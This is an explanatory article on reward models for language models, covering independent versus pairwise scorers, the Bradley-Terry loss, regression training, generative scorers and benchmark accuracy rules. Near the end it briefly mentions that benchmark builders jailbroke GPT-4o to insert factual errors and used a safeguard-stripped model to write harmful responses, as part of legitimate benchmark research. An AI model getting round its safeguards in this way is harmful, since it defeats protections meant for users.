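# Independent and pairwise reward models: how they are tested and what the accuracy gap between them means

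## Reward models and the two ways of judging a pair of responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which responses people prefer. The responses mostly come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write an answer to a user's text (the prompt). These systems usually produce two different answers when given the same prompt twice, and developers want to know which is better. They have far more answers to compare than they could pay people to read, so they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model on them, and use it to judge the rest.

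Developers build reward models in two ways. An *independent scorer* gives each response a number without seeing any other response. A *pairwise model* reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The choice affects how often the model agrees with people and how much compute each judgement takes.

### What reward models are for

Reward models are best known for their use in training. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but no such rules exist for a helpful answer or a good short story. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that human preferences are collected as a proxy because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a language model.

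*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked answers that the model had produced, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In the last step, which involved no human judgement, the language model wrote responses to prompts and the reward model gave each one a numerical score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model towards responses with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

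A reward model can also improve a system's answers without training the system further. In best-of-N selection, the system writes N responses and keeps the one the reward model rates highest. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tried this with eight responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On the AlpacaEval test, a response drawn at random from the eight beat GPT-4.1-nano's answer 14.2% of the time, while the one picked by the paper's own reward model beat it 20.0% of the time.

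Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged those contests. Automated judges are also used for this kind of evaluation, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds another use, filtering machine-written training examples. It also notes that developers can often do without a reward model if a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code, because the result of the check can be the reward.

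### How people supply the preferences

A record of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one the annotator preferred. Papers call the preferred response *chosen* and the other *rejected*. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such comparisons as among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. According to Lambert, they are appealing partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

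To build *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia took real user prompts and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five annotators then judged each pair independently. They chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marked that neither response was valid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and the published dataset has 40,476 samples.

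Before turning those judgements into training labels, Wang and colleagues discarded every sample that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each of the others, they kept the three judgements closest to one another and averaged them, dropping the sample if those three lay more than two grades apart. They released the samples that averaged to a tie but did not train their reward models on them. Agreement among annotators in the finished set is very high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because of this filtering, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

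Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors' raw agreement with each other was about 73%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent. Disagreement is worst when the two responses are similar and neither is clearly the right choice. Reward models therefore learn from some labels that another careful person would reverse.

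The label also carries less information than it may appear to. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced the answer to a binary signal before training. "Chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the other one in the pair, so both may be correct or both may be wrong.

Annotators sometimes compare more than two responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank between four and nine, which yields 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. In some datasets, a judge rates each response and the researchers pair a high-scoring one with a lower-scoring one. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without using a judge. Usually, though, a person sees both responses together, while an independent reward model scores each one without seeing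 the other.

### One prompt, two responses, two judges

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A is "Six minutes from boiling, then straight into cold water." Response B is "Boil it for a few minutes until it's done."

An independent scorer takes in the prompt and response A and returns a number, such as 1.2. In a separate run, it takes in the prompt and response B and returns another number, such as 0.4. Neither score depends on the other response.

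To turn two scores into a prediction about people, researchers put their difference through the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $e$ is about 2.718. The difference is 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and 1 divided by 1.45 is 0.69, so the scorer predicts that 69% of judgements will favour A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero, which left the predictions unchanged.

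If a third response, C, is added and scores 2.5, the scorer only has to run once more. The scores for A and B don't change, and the formula gives C a 79% chance of being preferred to A and an 89% chance against B.

A pairwise model takes the prompt, response A and response B as a single text. It returns the preference directly, either as a verdict ("A") or as a probability, say 80% for A. It doesn't compute a score for A, and the 80% may differ from what a scorer would have predicted. When the model processes "a few minutes" in B, it can compare that with "six minutes" in A, whereas a scorer that reads B alone has to detect the vagueness without that contrast. However, the pairwise verdict can change when the two responses swap places.

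When a third response, C, is added, the pairwise model has to compare it with both A and B. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 runs, while a scorer needs 8. For 128 responses, the numbers are 8,128 and 128. Sorting methods reduce the number of comparisons, but Jian and colleagues still consider pairwise models that write out their verdicts impractical for selection at that scale. The pairwise model also can't judge how good A is without another response to compare it with.

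Either kind of judge can be a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes an explanation and then a score or a verdict. In the scoring instruction that Jian and colleagues print, the model sees one response and must write a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. In the comparison instruction in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), the model sees two answers and a list of criteria, such as factual accuracy and suitable length, and must write a brief justification that ends in "A" or "B". Whether or not a model writes an explanation, it is independent if it reads one response at a time and pairwise if it reads two together.

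### Trained on pairs, scoring one at a time

The most common confusion in this subject comes from the word "pairwise", which papers use for both a model that reads two responses and a training objective computed on two responses. A training objective, or *loss*, is the quantity that training tries to make small. Most independent scorers learn from a *pairwise loss*.

In the egg example, suppose the annotator chose A. The training program scores A alone at 1.2 and B alone at 0.4, then combines the two scores in a formula that penalises the model for the 31% probability it assigned to B. This formula is called the Bradley-Terry loss, after a statistical model from 1952. The resulting update raises A's score and lowers B's. The two texts are never in the same input, and after training the model takes one prompt and one response and returns one number.

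Conversely, a model can return one number per response without scoring the responses independently. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for answers about images and videos that takes all the candidate responses in a single input and returns a score for each. With two candidates, its loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss. But the model has access to the earlier responses when it scores a later one, so the later score can depend on them.

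| Model | Reads in one run | Returns | Learns from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model (Ouyang and colleagues) | Prompt, one response | A number | Pairwise loss on two separately computed scores | Independent scorer |
| PaTaRM (Jian and colleagues) | Prompt, one response | Written assessment and a score | Rewards for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one | Independent scorer |
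| Pairwise generative models, as Jian and colleagues describe them | Prompt, two responses | "A" or "B", or a written comparison | Pairs with a known winner | Pairwise model |
| The joint model of Yang and colleagues | Prompt, all responses | A number for each response | A loss over all the scores, equal to the pairwise loss for two | Pairwise model, when it reads two responses |

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a pairwise loss with regression, which trains a model to reproduce a numerical rating for each response. The evidence it collects is mixed. Guan and colleagues (2025) got better results by training on pairs in their work on mathematical reasoning, while Christiano and colleagues (2017), who trained systems to play Atari games, found that neither approach was consistently better. Either objective can produce a model that scores each response on its own, so these results do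 not settle whether it helps to read two responses together.

Papers also call independent scorers pointwise, scalar, absolute or single-response reward models. "Scalar" refers to the single number a model outputs, so the term would also fit Yang and colleagues' model. "Discriminative" usually describes a model that returns a number without writing any text, and "generative" describes one that writes text, but neither term specifies how many responses the model reads. Liu and colleagues note that reward models are also called verifiers, especially in work on mathematics. The safest way to classify a model is to check what input it receives when judging.

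### The puzzle

Both kinds of reward model learn from the same sort of comparisons, but pairwise models, which read both responses together, are often more accurate than independent models, which score each response alone. Yang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 64.8% for pairwise models against 54.0% for independent ones with one base model, and 65.1% against 63.0% with another. Outside language, *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which concerns computer-generated driving scenes, reports 95% against 91% for judging images of vehicles. One possible explanation is that differences are easier to pick up with both responses in the input. Another is that the test favors pairwise models, because both kinds are graded on choices that annotators usually made with the two responses side by side. A third is that how much people like a response depends on what it is compared with, in which case no single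 score per response could reproduce all their choices.

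## How an independent scorer gives one response a number

### From text to score

Most independent scorers are language models with the output layer replaced. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*, using the tokens up to that point. In an ordinary language model, the output layer turns the last hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine what the model writes next. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the output layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number.

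Scoring response A from the egg example takes one pass. The program joins the prompt and the response into one text, puts a marker at the end, and runs the language model over it. It then takes the final-layer hidden state at the end marker. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the final token or the end-of-sequence token as the usual source of the reward. The output layer multiplies each number in that hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

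$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $h$ is the hidden state at the end marker and $w$ is the list of weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the hidden state has 3,072 numbers, so the new output layer needs 3,072 weights, compared with about three billion in the rest of the model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Nvidia study, reports that scoring a response this way takes about as much compute as generating one token, while a model that writes out a comparison can generate hundreds.

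The choice of language model matters because nearly all the judging happens inside it. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 different chat models and measured them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 labelled pairs. Replacing the most common starting point, a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. The language model's earlier training also mattered. A reward model built on the raw Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version already trained on example answers scored 84.2. Differences this large can easily exceed the effect of reading two responses together instead of one at a time, so a fair comparison between an independent scorer and a pairwise model must build both on the same language model.

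### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model began as a way of rating competitors from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that reward modelling is an odd use for it, because a response in a preference dataset usually takes part in only one comparison. In a public arena that ranks whole chatbots, 130 systems took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. If every response had its own separate rating, one that won its only comparison could have any strength up to infinity, and a new response would have no score. Sports analysts had the same problem with new teams, so they predicted a team's strength from features such as its funding. A reward model likewise predicts a response's strength, using the hidden state as the features.

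The derivation starts with a positive strength $p$ for each response. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

The probability of the opposite verdict is $p_B/(p_A + p_B)$, so the odds in favour of A are $p_A/p_B$. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so Lambert and others define the score as the logarithm of the strength, $r = \log p$. Taking logarithms of the odds then gives the assumption in its usual form:

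$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B$$

Solving for $P$ gives the logistic formula used earlier for the egg responses. Their score difference of 0.8 corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1. The equation assumes that every preference depends on two scores that exist before anyone compares the responses. This is a strong assumption about people, and some patterns of preference cannot fit it.

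Training looks for the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the probability of the label is $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability of the whole dataset is the product over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

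$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

### What an update does to a pair

The gradient of the loss measures how much a small change in each score would change the loss. If $P$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, the gradient is $-(1-P)$ for the chosen score and $+(1-P)$ for the rejected score. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score, each by $1-P$ times the step size.

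| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the label | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

In the egg example again, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, and the step size is 0.1. If the annotator chose A, the model has the order right and the push is 0.31. A moves to 1.231 and B to 0.369, so the difference grows from 0.8 to 0.862. If the annotator chose B, the model has the order wrong and the push is 0.69. A falls to 1.131 and B rises to 0.469, so the difference shrinks to 0.662. In a real model, the update changes the weights, not the scores directly, so the scores of other responses change too.

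The push shrinks as the scores of a correctly ordered pair move apart, but it never reaches zero. Disagreement among annotators stops the scores from separating further. If seven out of ten people prefer A, seven labels push the scores apart with force $1-P$ each, where $P$ is the predicted probability that A is preferred, and three push them together with force $P$ each. These forces balance when $P$ is 0.7, which is a score difference of about 0.85. When every label favors the same response, the forces never balance and the scores can drift a long way. The best Bradley-Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave the RewardBench responses scores between −33.50 and 2.654.

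### Why scores from different prompts may not be comparable

Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt. The loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

$$[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

Every loss value, the comparison accuracy and the winner of any best-of-N selection stay the same. Preference data of this kind therefore does not determine which set of constants the model learns.

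The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose the egg responses score 1.2 and 0.4, and two answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" score 0.9 for Canberra and −2.0 for Sydney. A developer who keeps the two best-scoring responses for a training set gets the good egg answer and Canberra. Adding 5 to both Australian scores leaves the scorer's loss unchanged but raises them to 5.9 and 3.0, so the developer now keeps Canberra and Sydney.

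In practice the constants are less arbitrary than this suggests. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six open reward models and a pool of responses to 378 prompts, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of responses that a model scored highest gave an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. They then removed each prompt's constant by subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were among the three models trained on pairwise preferences. So although their training loss did not fix the constants, these models had learned something useful about which prompts had better answers in the pool. One plausible reason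 is that the same weights score every prompt, so a feature that marks a good answer to one question raises scores elsewhere too. Pairwise training does not guarantee this, and the size of the drop varied with the models that wrote the reference responses.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. The common practice is to train only on pairs that share a prompt, but Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason for this restriction. The constants should not matter for reinforcement learning anyway, because adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

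### Training on ratings instead

When people have rated each response separately, a developer can train the scorer by regression. The loss is the squared error $(r - v)^2$, where $r$ is the model's score and $v$ is the human rating, so a response that people rated 3 and the model scored 5 adds 4 to the loss. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the resulting score has meaning by itself because it is on the same scale as the human ratings. If that scale runs from 0 to 4, where 4 is a perfectly helpful answer, the model's scores mostly stay in that range.

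Regression fixes the prompt constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss for a group of $n$ responses to one prompt into two parts. With $e_j = r_j - v_j$ for the error on response $j$ and $\bar{e}$ for the average error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^2$$

The sum on the right measures errors in how the responses compare with one another, and $\bar{e}^2$ measures the error in the average score for the prompt's responses. If people rated two responses 4 and 2 and the model scored them 5 and 3, the model got the difference right, and the whole loss of 1 comes from $\bar{e}^2$. If the model scored them 2.9 and 3.1, it got the average right but the order wrong, and the whole loss of 1.21 comes from the sum.

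A small enough squared error on each response also guarantees good comparisons. If no score is off by more than 0.2, the difference between any two scores is off by at most 0.4. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses a version of this argument to show that accurate individual scores lead to accurate preference probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can get every difference right even when all its scores are off by the same amount.

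However, because a model has limited capacity, training it to predict the level may make it worse at comparing responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training small Qwen3 models with and without the level term. On HelpSteer, a dataset with four rated responses per prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter model without the term ordered slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the model with it selected responses across prompts that people had rated 0.118 points higher. On the later HelpSteer2 data, the level term also improved ordering, from 65.0% to 68.1%. In these tests, the term's effect on comparison accuracy was small, and its direction depended on the data.

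HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, tested regression against Bradley-Terry training more fairly than earlier comparisons, which had used different data for each method because regression needs ratings and Bradley-Terry needs preferences. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales, then said which of the two they preferred and how strongly, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Each reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and learned from these annotations. The preference data, released in October 2024, had 6,766 training pairs.

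Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss, Wang and colleagues tried two versions that use the strength of preference, $m$. The margin version, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$, subtracts the strength from the score difference, and the scaled version, $-m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, multiplies the whole loss by it. For a "much better" pair ($m = 3$) with a score difference of 0.8, the plain loss is 0.37, the margin loss 2.31 and the scaled loss 1.11. The margin version keeps pushing the two scores apart strongly until their difference is well past 3, whereas the scaled version gives the pair three times the weight.

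On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness scored 93.0. The plain and margin versions of the Bradley-Terry loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled version scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the two approaches are about equally good if the Bradley-Terry loss uses the strength of preference. That seems right, since chance variation on a test of this size is roughly half a point. Combining the approaches, by training a regression model further with the scaled loss, raised the score to 93.7. The two kinds of annotation overlap only in part, which may explain the gain. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

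Later work has not consistently favored either loss. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with each loss, and average accuracy on two harder benchmarks was 71.6% with Bradley-Terry and 68.9% with squared error. Its data came from HelpSteer3-Preference, which records comparisons rather than separate ratings and so suits Bradley-Terry. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained regression models on several rated qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and had to combine the predicted scores into one number before testing. They tried many weightings and kept the one that ordered the most validation pairs correctly, so these models still depended on preference labels.

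### When a pairwise loss provably helps

*Pointwise or Pairwise*, by Lee and colleagues, works out conditions under which training on differences beats training on the ratings themselves. It assumes a dataset with $N_x$ prompts and several rated responses for each, or $N$ ratings in total, and compares two ways of fitting a scorer $f$. *Value regression* minimises the average of

$$\left(f(x, y_j) - v_j\right)^2$$

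over all responses. *Value difference regression* minimises the average of

$$\left(\left[f(x, y_j) - f(x, y_k)\right] - \left[v_j - v_k\right]\right)^2$$

over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. Both use the same ratings, and both produce an independent scorer.

The central assumption is that the average rating a response would receive, $v^*$, splits into two terms:

$$v^*(x, y) = f^*(x, y) + b^*(x)$$

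The scorer can learn the term $f^*$. The term $b^*$ can be anything, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt. For example, an annotator who scores every response to a prompt lower because the prompt irritates them contributes to $b^*$. Economists and statisticians call an unwanted term like this a nuisance. The model is semiparametric because $f^*$ has a known form and $b^*$ does not.

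Suppose the two responses to one prompt have ratings of 4 and 3, and those to another have 2 and 1. Value regression fits the ratings themselves, including the two-point drop from the first prompt to the second. If the scorer can't represent that drop, it will distort something else to get closer. Value difference regression fits a difference of 1 for both prompts, and the drop doesn't affect it because $b^*$ cancels.

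Lee and colleagues turn this into bounds on the error, with high probability. The error here is the squared error in how a scorer rates responses relative to the average for their prompt, which is what matters for choosing between them. For a finite set of candidate scorers, leaving out constant factors, the bounds are

$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

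$$\text{value difference regression:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain with the best available scorer because that scorer cannot represent $b^*$. $F$ is the largest score any candidate can give, $R$ is the largest possible rating, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the ratings, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. More data shrinks every term except $2\varepsilon$, which appears only in the bound for value regression. Bounds are only upper limits, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression keeps choosing a worse response however many prompts it has, while the difference method's choices become optimal.

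The difference method does not always have the advantage. Lee and colleagues also consider scorers that compute a weighted sum of features, as the output layer of a reward model does. The difference method again has no $\varepsilon$ term, so the nuisance adds no bias. But its variance, the error from having limited data, depends on how much the features differ between responses to the same prompt. In one of their examples, a single feature equals 2 in 1% of responses and 1 in the others. Every rating gives information about that feature's weight, but a pair does so only if the two values differ, which happens in about 2% of pairs. In the other pairs, the feature's contribution cancels along with the nuisance. In the bounds, the factor that measures this problem is about 50 for the difference method and about 4 for value regression. It belongs to a term that shrinks as $1/N^2$, so it matters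 most when data is scarce.

Simulations showed the same pattern. With no nuisance, value regression chose better responses than the difference method in every run where the two could differ. When informative pairs were rare and the nuisance grew, the difference method chose better responses.

Lee and colleagues also fitted both kinds of scorer to fixed hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B, using 800 training prompts. The difference method did significantly better with 64 or more rated responses per prompt, and with 512 it reduced the shortfall from the best available response by between 9.7% and 24.0%. Most preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. The ratings came from three existing reward models, not from people. The reduction was largest with the one reward model that had learned from ratings, although the other two might be expected to favour the difference method because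 they had learned from pairwise preferences, which leaves their prompt constants free.

The theory covers squared differences. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, although a nuisance term that depends only on the prompt cancels there for the same reason. They also leave open how well the central assumption fits real language-model data.

### Scorers that write before they score

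A generative scorer, which writes a critique before its score, keeps the language model's original output layer and produces both as ordinary text. Song and colleagues describe this as a product of two probabilities:

$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

The model first samples a critique $c$, then a score $s$ that depends on it. Because it samples each token from the probabilities it computes, a second run can produce a different critique and score. One critique might include the point that "a few minutes" is too vague for a soft-boiled egg and lead to a score of 4 for response B, while another might omit it and lead to a 7.

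The Bradley-Terry formula needs one score per response, but this scorer produces a distribution of scores. Song and colleagues therefore average over the distribution, defining the probability that people prefer the chosen response as the expected value of $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$, where $s^c$ and $s^r$ are scores sampled independently for the chosen and rejected responses. They estimate this by sampling several scores for each response and comparing every score in one group with every score in the other. Because each score is text sampled from the model, training can't adjust it directly as it can a scalar score. Their method, IRPM, instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for good samples.

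Suppose that the model scores the chosen response four times and gives 8, 7, 5 and 8, an average of 7. It scores the rejected response 6, 4, 8 and 4, an average of 5.5. Each sample for the chosen response earns +1 if it is above the rejected group's average and −1 otherwise, so the rewards are +1, +1, −1 and +1. Each sample for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the chosen group's average, which gives +1, +1, −1 and +1 again. Any output that breaks the required format loses half a point. In symbols, with $\delta$ as an optional margin,

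$$\text{reward}(s^c_i) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^c_i > \bar{s}^r + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{reward}(s^r_j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^r_j < \bar{s}^c - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Group relative policy optimisation, a variant of the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, then compares each reward with the average for its group. The chosen group's average reward is 0.5, so the samples that scored 8, 7 and 8 have above-average rewards, and the one that scored 5 has a reward well below average. The update makes the text of the first three, including their critiques, more likely and the text of the fourth less likely. Over many pairs, the model learns to write the kinds of critique that lead to a score on the correct side.

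The rule ignores how far each sample is from the other group's average. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding each sample with its average value of $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$ against the other group, but training collapsed. The model could always increase its reward by widening the difference, even when the order was already right, and comparing rewards within each group amplified this effect until the scores reached the extremes. With the plus-or-minus-one rule, once all four samples are on the correct side, they get the same reward, so none is above average and the group stops changing the model.

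The margin $\delta$ depends on how strongly annotators preferred one response. It is 0 for pairs marked "better" and 1 for pairs marked "much better", so in the second case a sample has to beat the other group's average by a full point. Song and colleagues dropped pairs with weaker preferences or very long texts, which left about 21,000 training pairs. Groups of four samples worked better than groups of two, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. The resulting scorers were nearly as accurate as pairwise generative models. To check whether the critiques matched the scores, Song and colleagues asked GPT-5 to infer the scores from 2,000 critiques alone. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores.

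Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this training compares only responses to the same prompt. Adding a point to all eight scores in the example would change none of the rewards, so training still doesn't determine the constant for each prompt, although a written scale with a fixed top and bottom limits how much it can vary.

A model that writes its scores can also easily give both responses the same number, which rarely happens with scalar scores. In Song and colleagues' benchmark tests, 8.2% of pairs tied. Averaging two samples per response reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47% but took eight times as much compute.

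## How scores are tested on chosen and rejected responses

### Counting wins

Researchers test a reward model on labelled pairs it did not see in training. An independent scorer scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. With a pairwise model, the pair counts as a win if the model judges the chosen response better. *Comparison accuracy* is the number of wins divided by the number of pairs, so a model that guesses gets about 50%.

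*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure for RewardBench. It computed accuracy separately for chat, harder chat, safety, reasoning and a group of older test sets, then averaged the five results, giving the older sets half weight partly because their labels were noisy. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, for example, got 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on the older sets, so its final score was (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 74.3/2) / 4.5, or 89.0. With this averaging, the 358 ordinary chat pairs count as much as the 1,431 reasoning pairs.

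The table below works through six invented pairs, one of them a tie, under three rules for ties.

| Pair | Category | Chosen score | Rejected score | Tie is a loss | Tie gets half credit | Random break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Chat | 0.9 | −2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Chat | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Chat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 |
| 5 | Maths | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
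| 6 | Maths | −1.3 | −2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All six pairs | | | | 66.7% | 75.0% | 83.3% or 66.7% |
| Average of the two categories | | | | 75.0% | 81.3% | 87.5% or 75.0% |

Breaking ties at random gives the same result on average as half credit, but it adds noise. With 28 ties among 350 pairs, that noise typically moves the result by about 0.8 percentage points.

Suppose a scorer gives the chosen response a higher score in 72% of pairs, a lower score in 20% and the same score in 8%. Its accuracy is 72% if ties count as losses and 76% if they get half credit. The difference is always half the tie rate. A tie rate of 8% is realistic for models that write their scores, since Song and colleagues' models tied on 8.2% of pairs. A pairwise model that must answer "A" or "B" can't tie, so counting ties as losses lowers only the scorer's accuracy. In this example, that widens the accuracy gap by up to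 4 points. Half credit seems fairer, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns two equal scores into a prediction of 50%.

RewardBench and several later benchmarks count a win only when the chosen response scores strictly higher. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applied that rule to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, used as a judge. Its accuracy was 58.2% when it judged the candidates as a list and 43.8% when it rated them one at a time. An accuracy below 50% probably reflects ties, since even a judge with no skill should choose correctly on about half of the pairs it doesn't tie. If the model tied on 29% of pairs when rating one at a time, giving half credit for ties would add 14.5 points and close the gap.

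Tests of pairwise models need a rule for order, because the verdict can change when the responses swap places. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) ran every pairwise judge twice, once in each order. It counted a pair as correct if both verdicts were right, or if one was right and the other was a tie. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that guesses "A" or "B" at random in each run gets 25%, and one that always picks the first response gets 0%. An independent scorer that guesses still gets 50%, because its scores don't depend on the order. A pairwise judge that is right in 75% of its runs could get anything from 50% to 75%. This rule therefore tends to shrink the accuracy gap, whereas treating ties as losses widens it.

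### Where the pairs and labels come from

The simplest way to build a pair with a known winner is to match a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Some of RewardBench's chat pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, and others compare answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. In the harder chat section, many rejected responses look good but answer a slightly different prompt. Each code pair contains a working program and one with a bug. For dangerous requests, the chosen response is a refusal, and for harmless requests that only sound dangerous, it is a helpful answer.

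Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that when different models write the two responses, a reward model can choose correctly by recognising the stronger model's style. RewardBench has also become too easy. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. Tan and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and code pairs, and suspect that reward models had been trained on some of the same data.

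Liu and colleagues therefore used one model, GPT-4o, to write both responses in most of their pairs. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. For the chat pairs, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For the safety pairs, a different model with its safeguards removed wrote the harmful responses.

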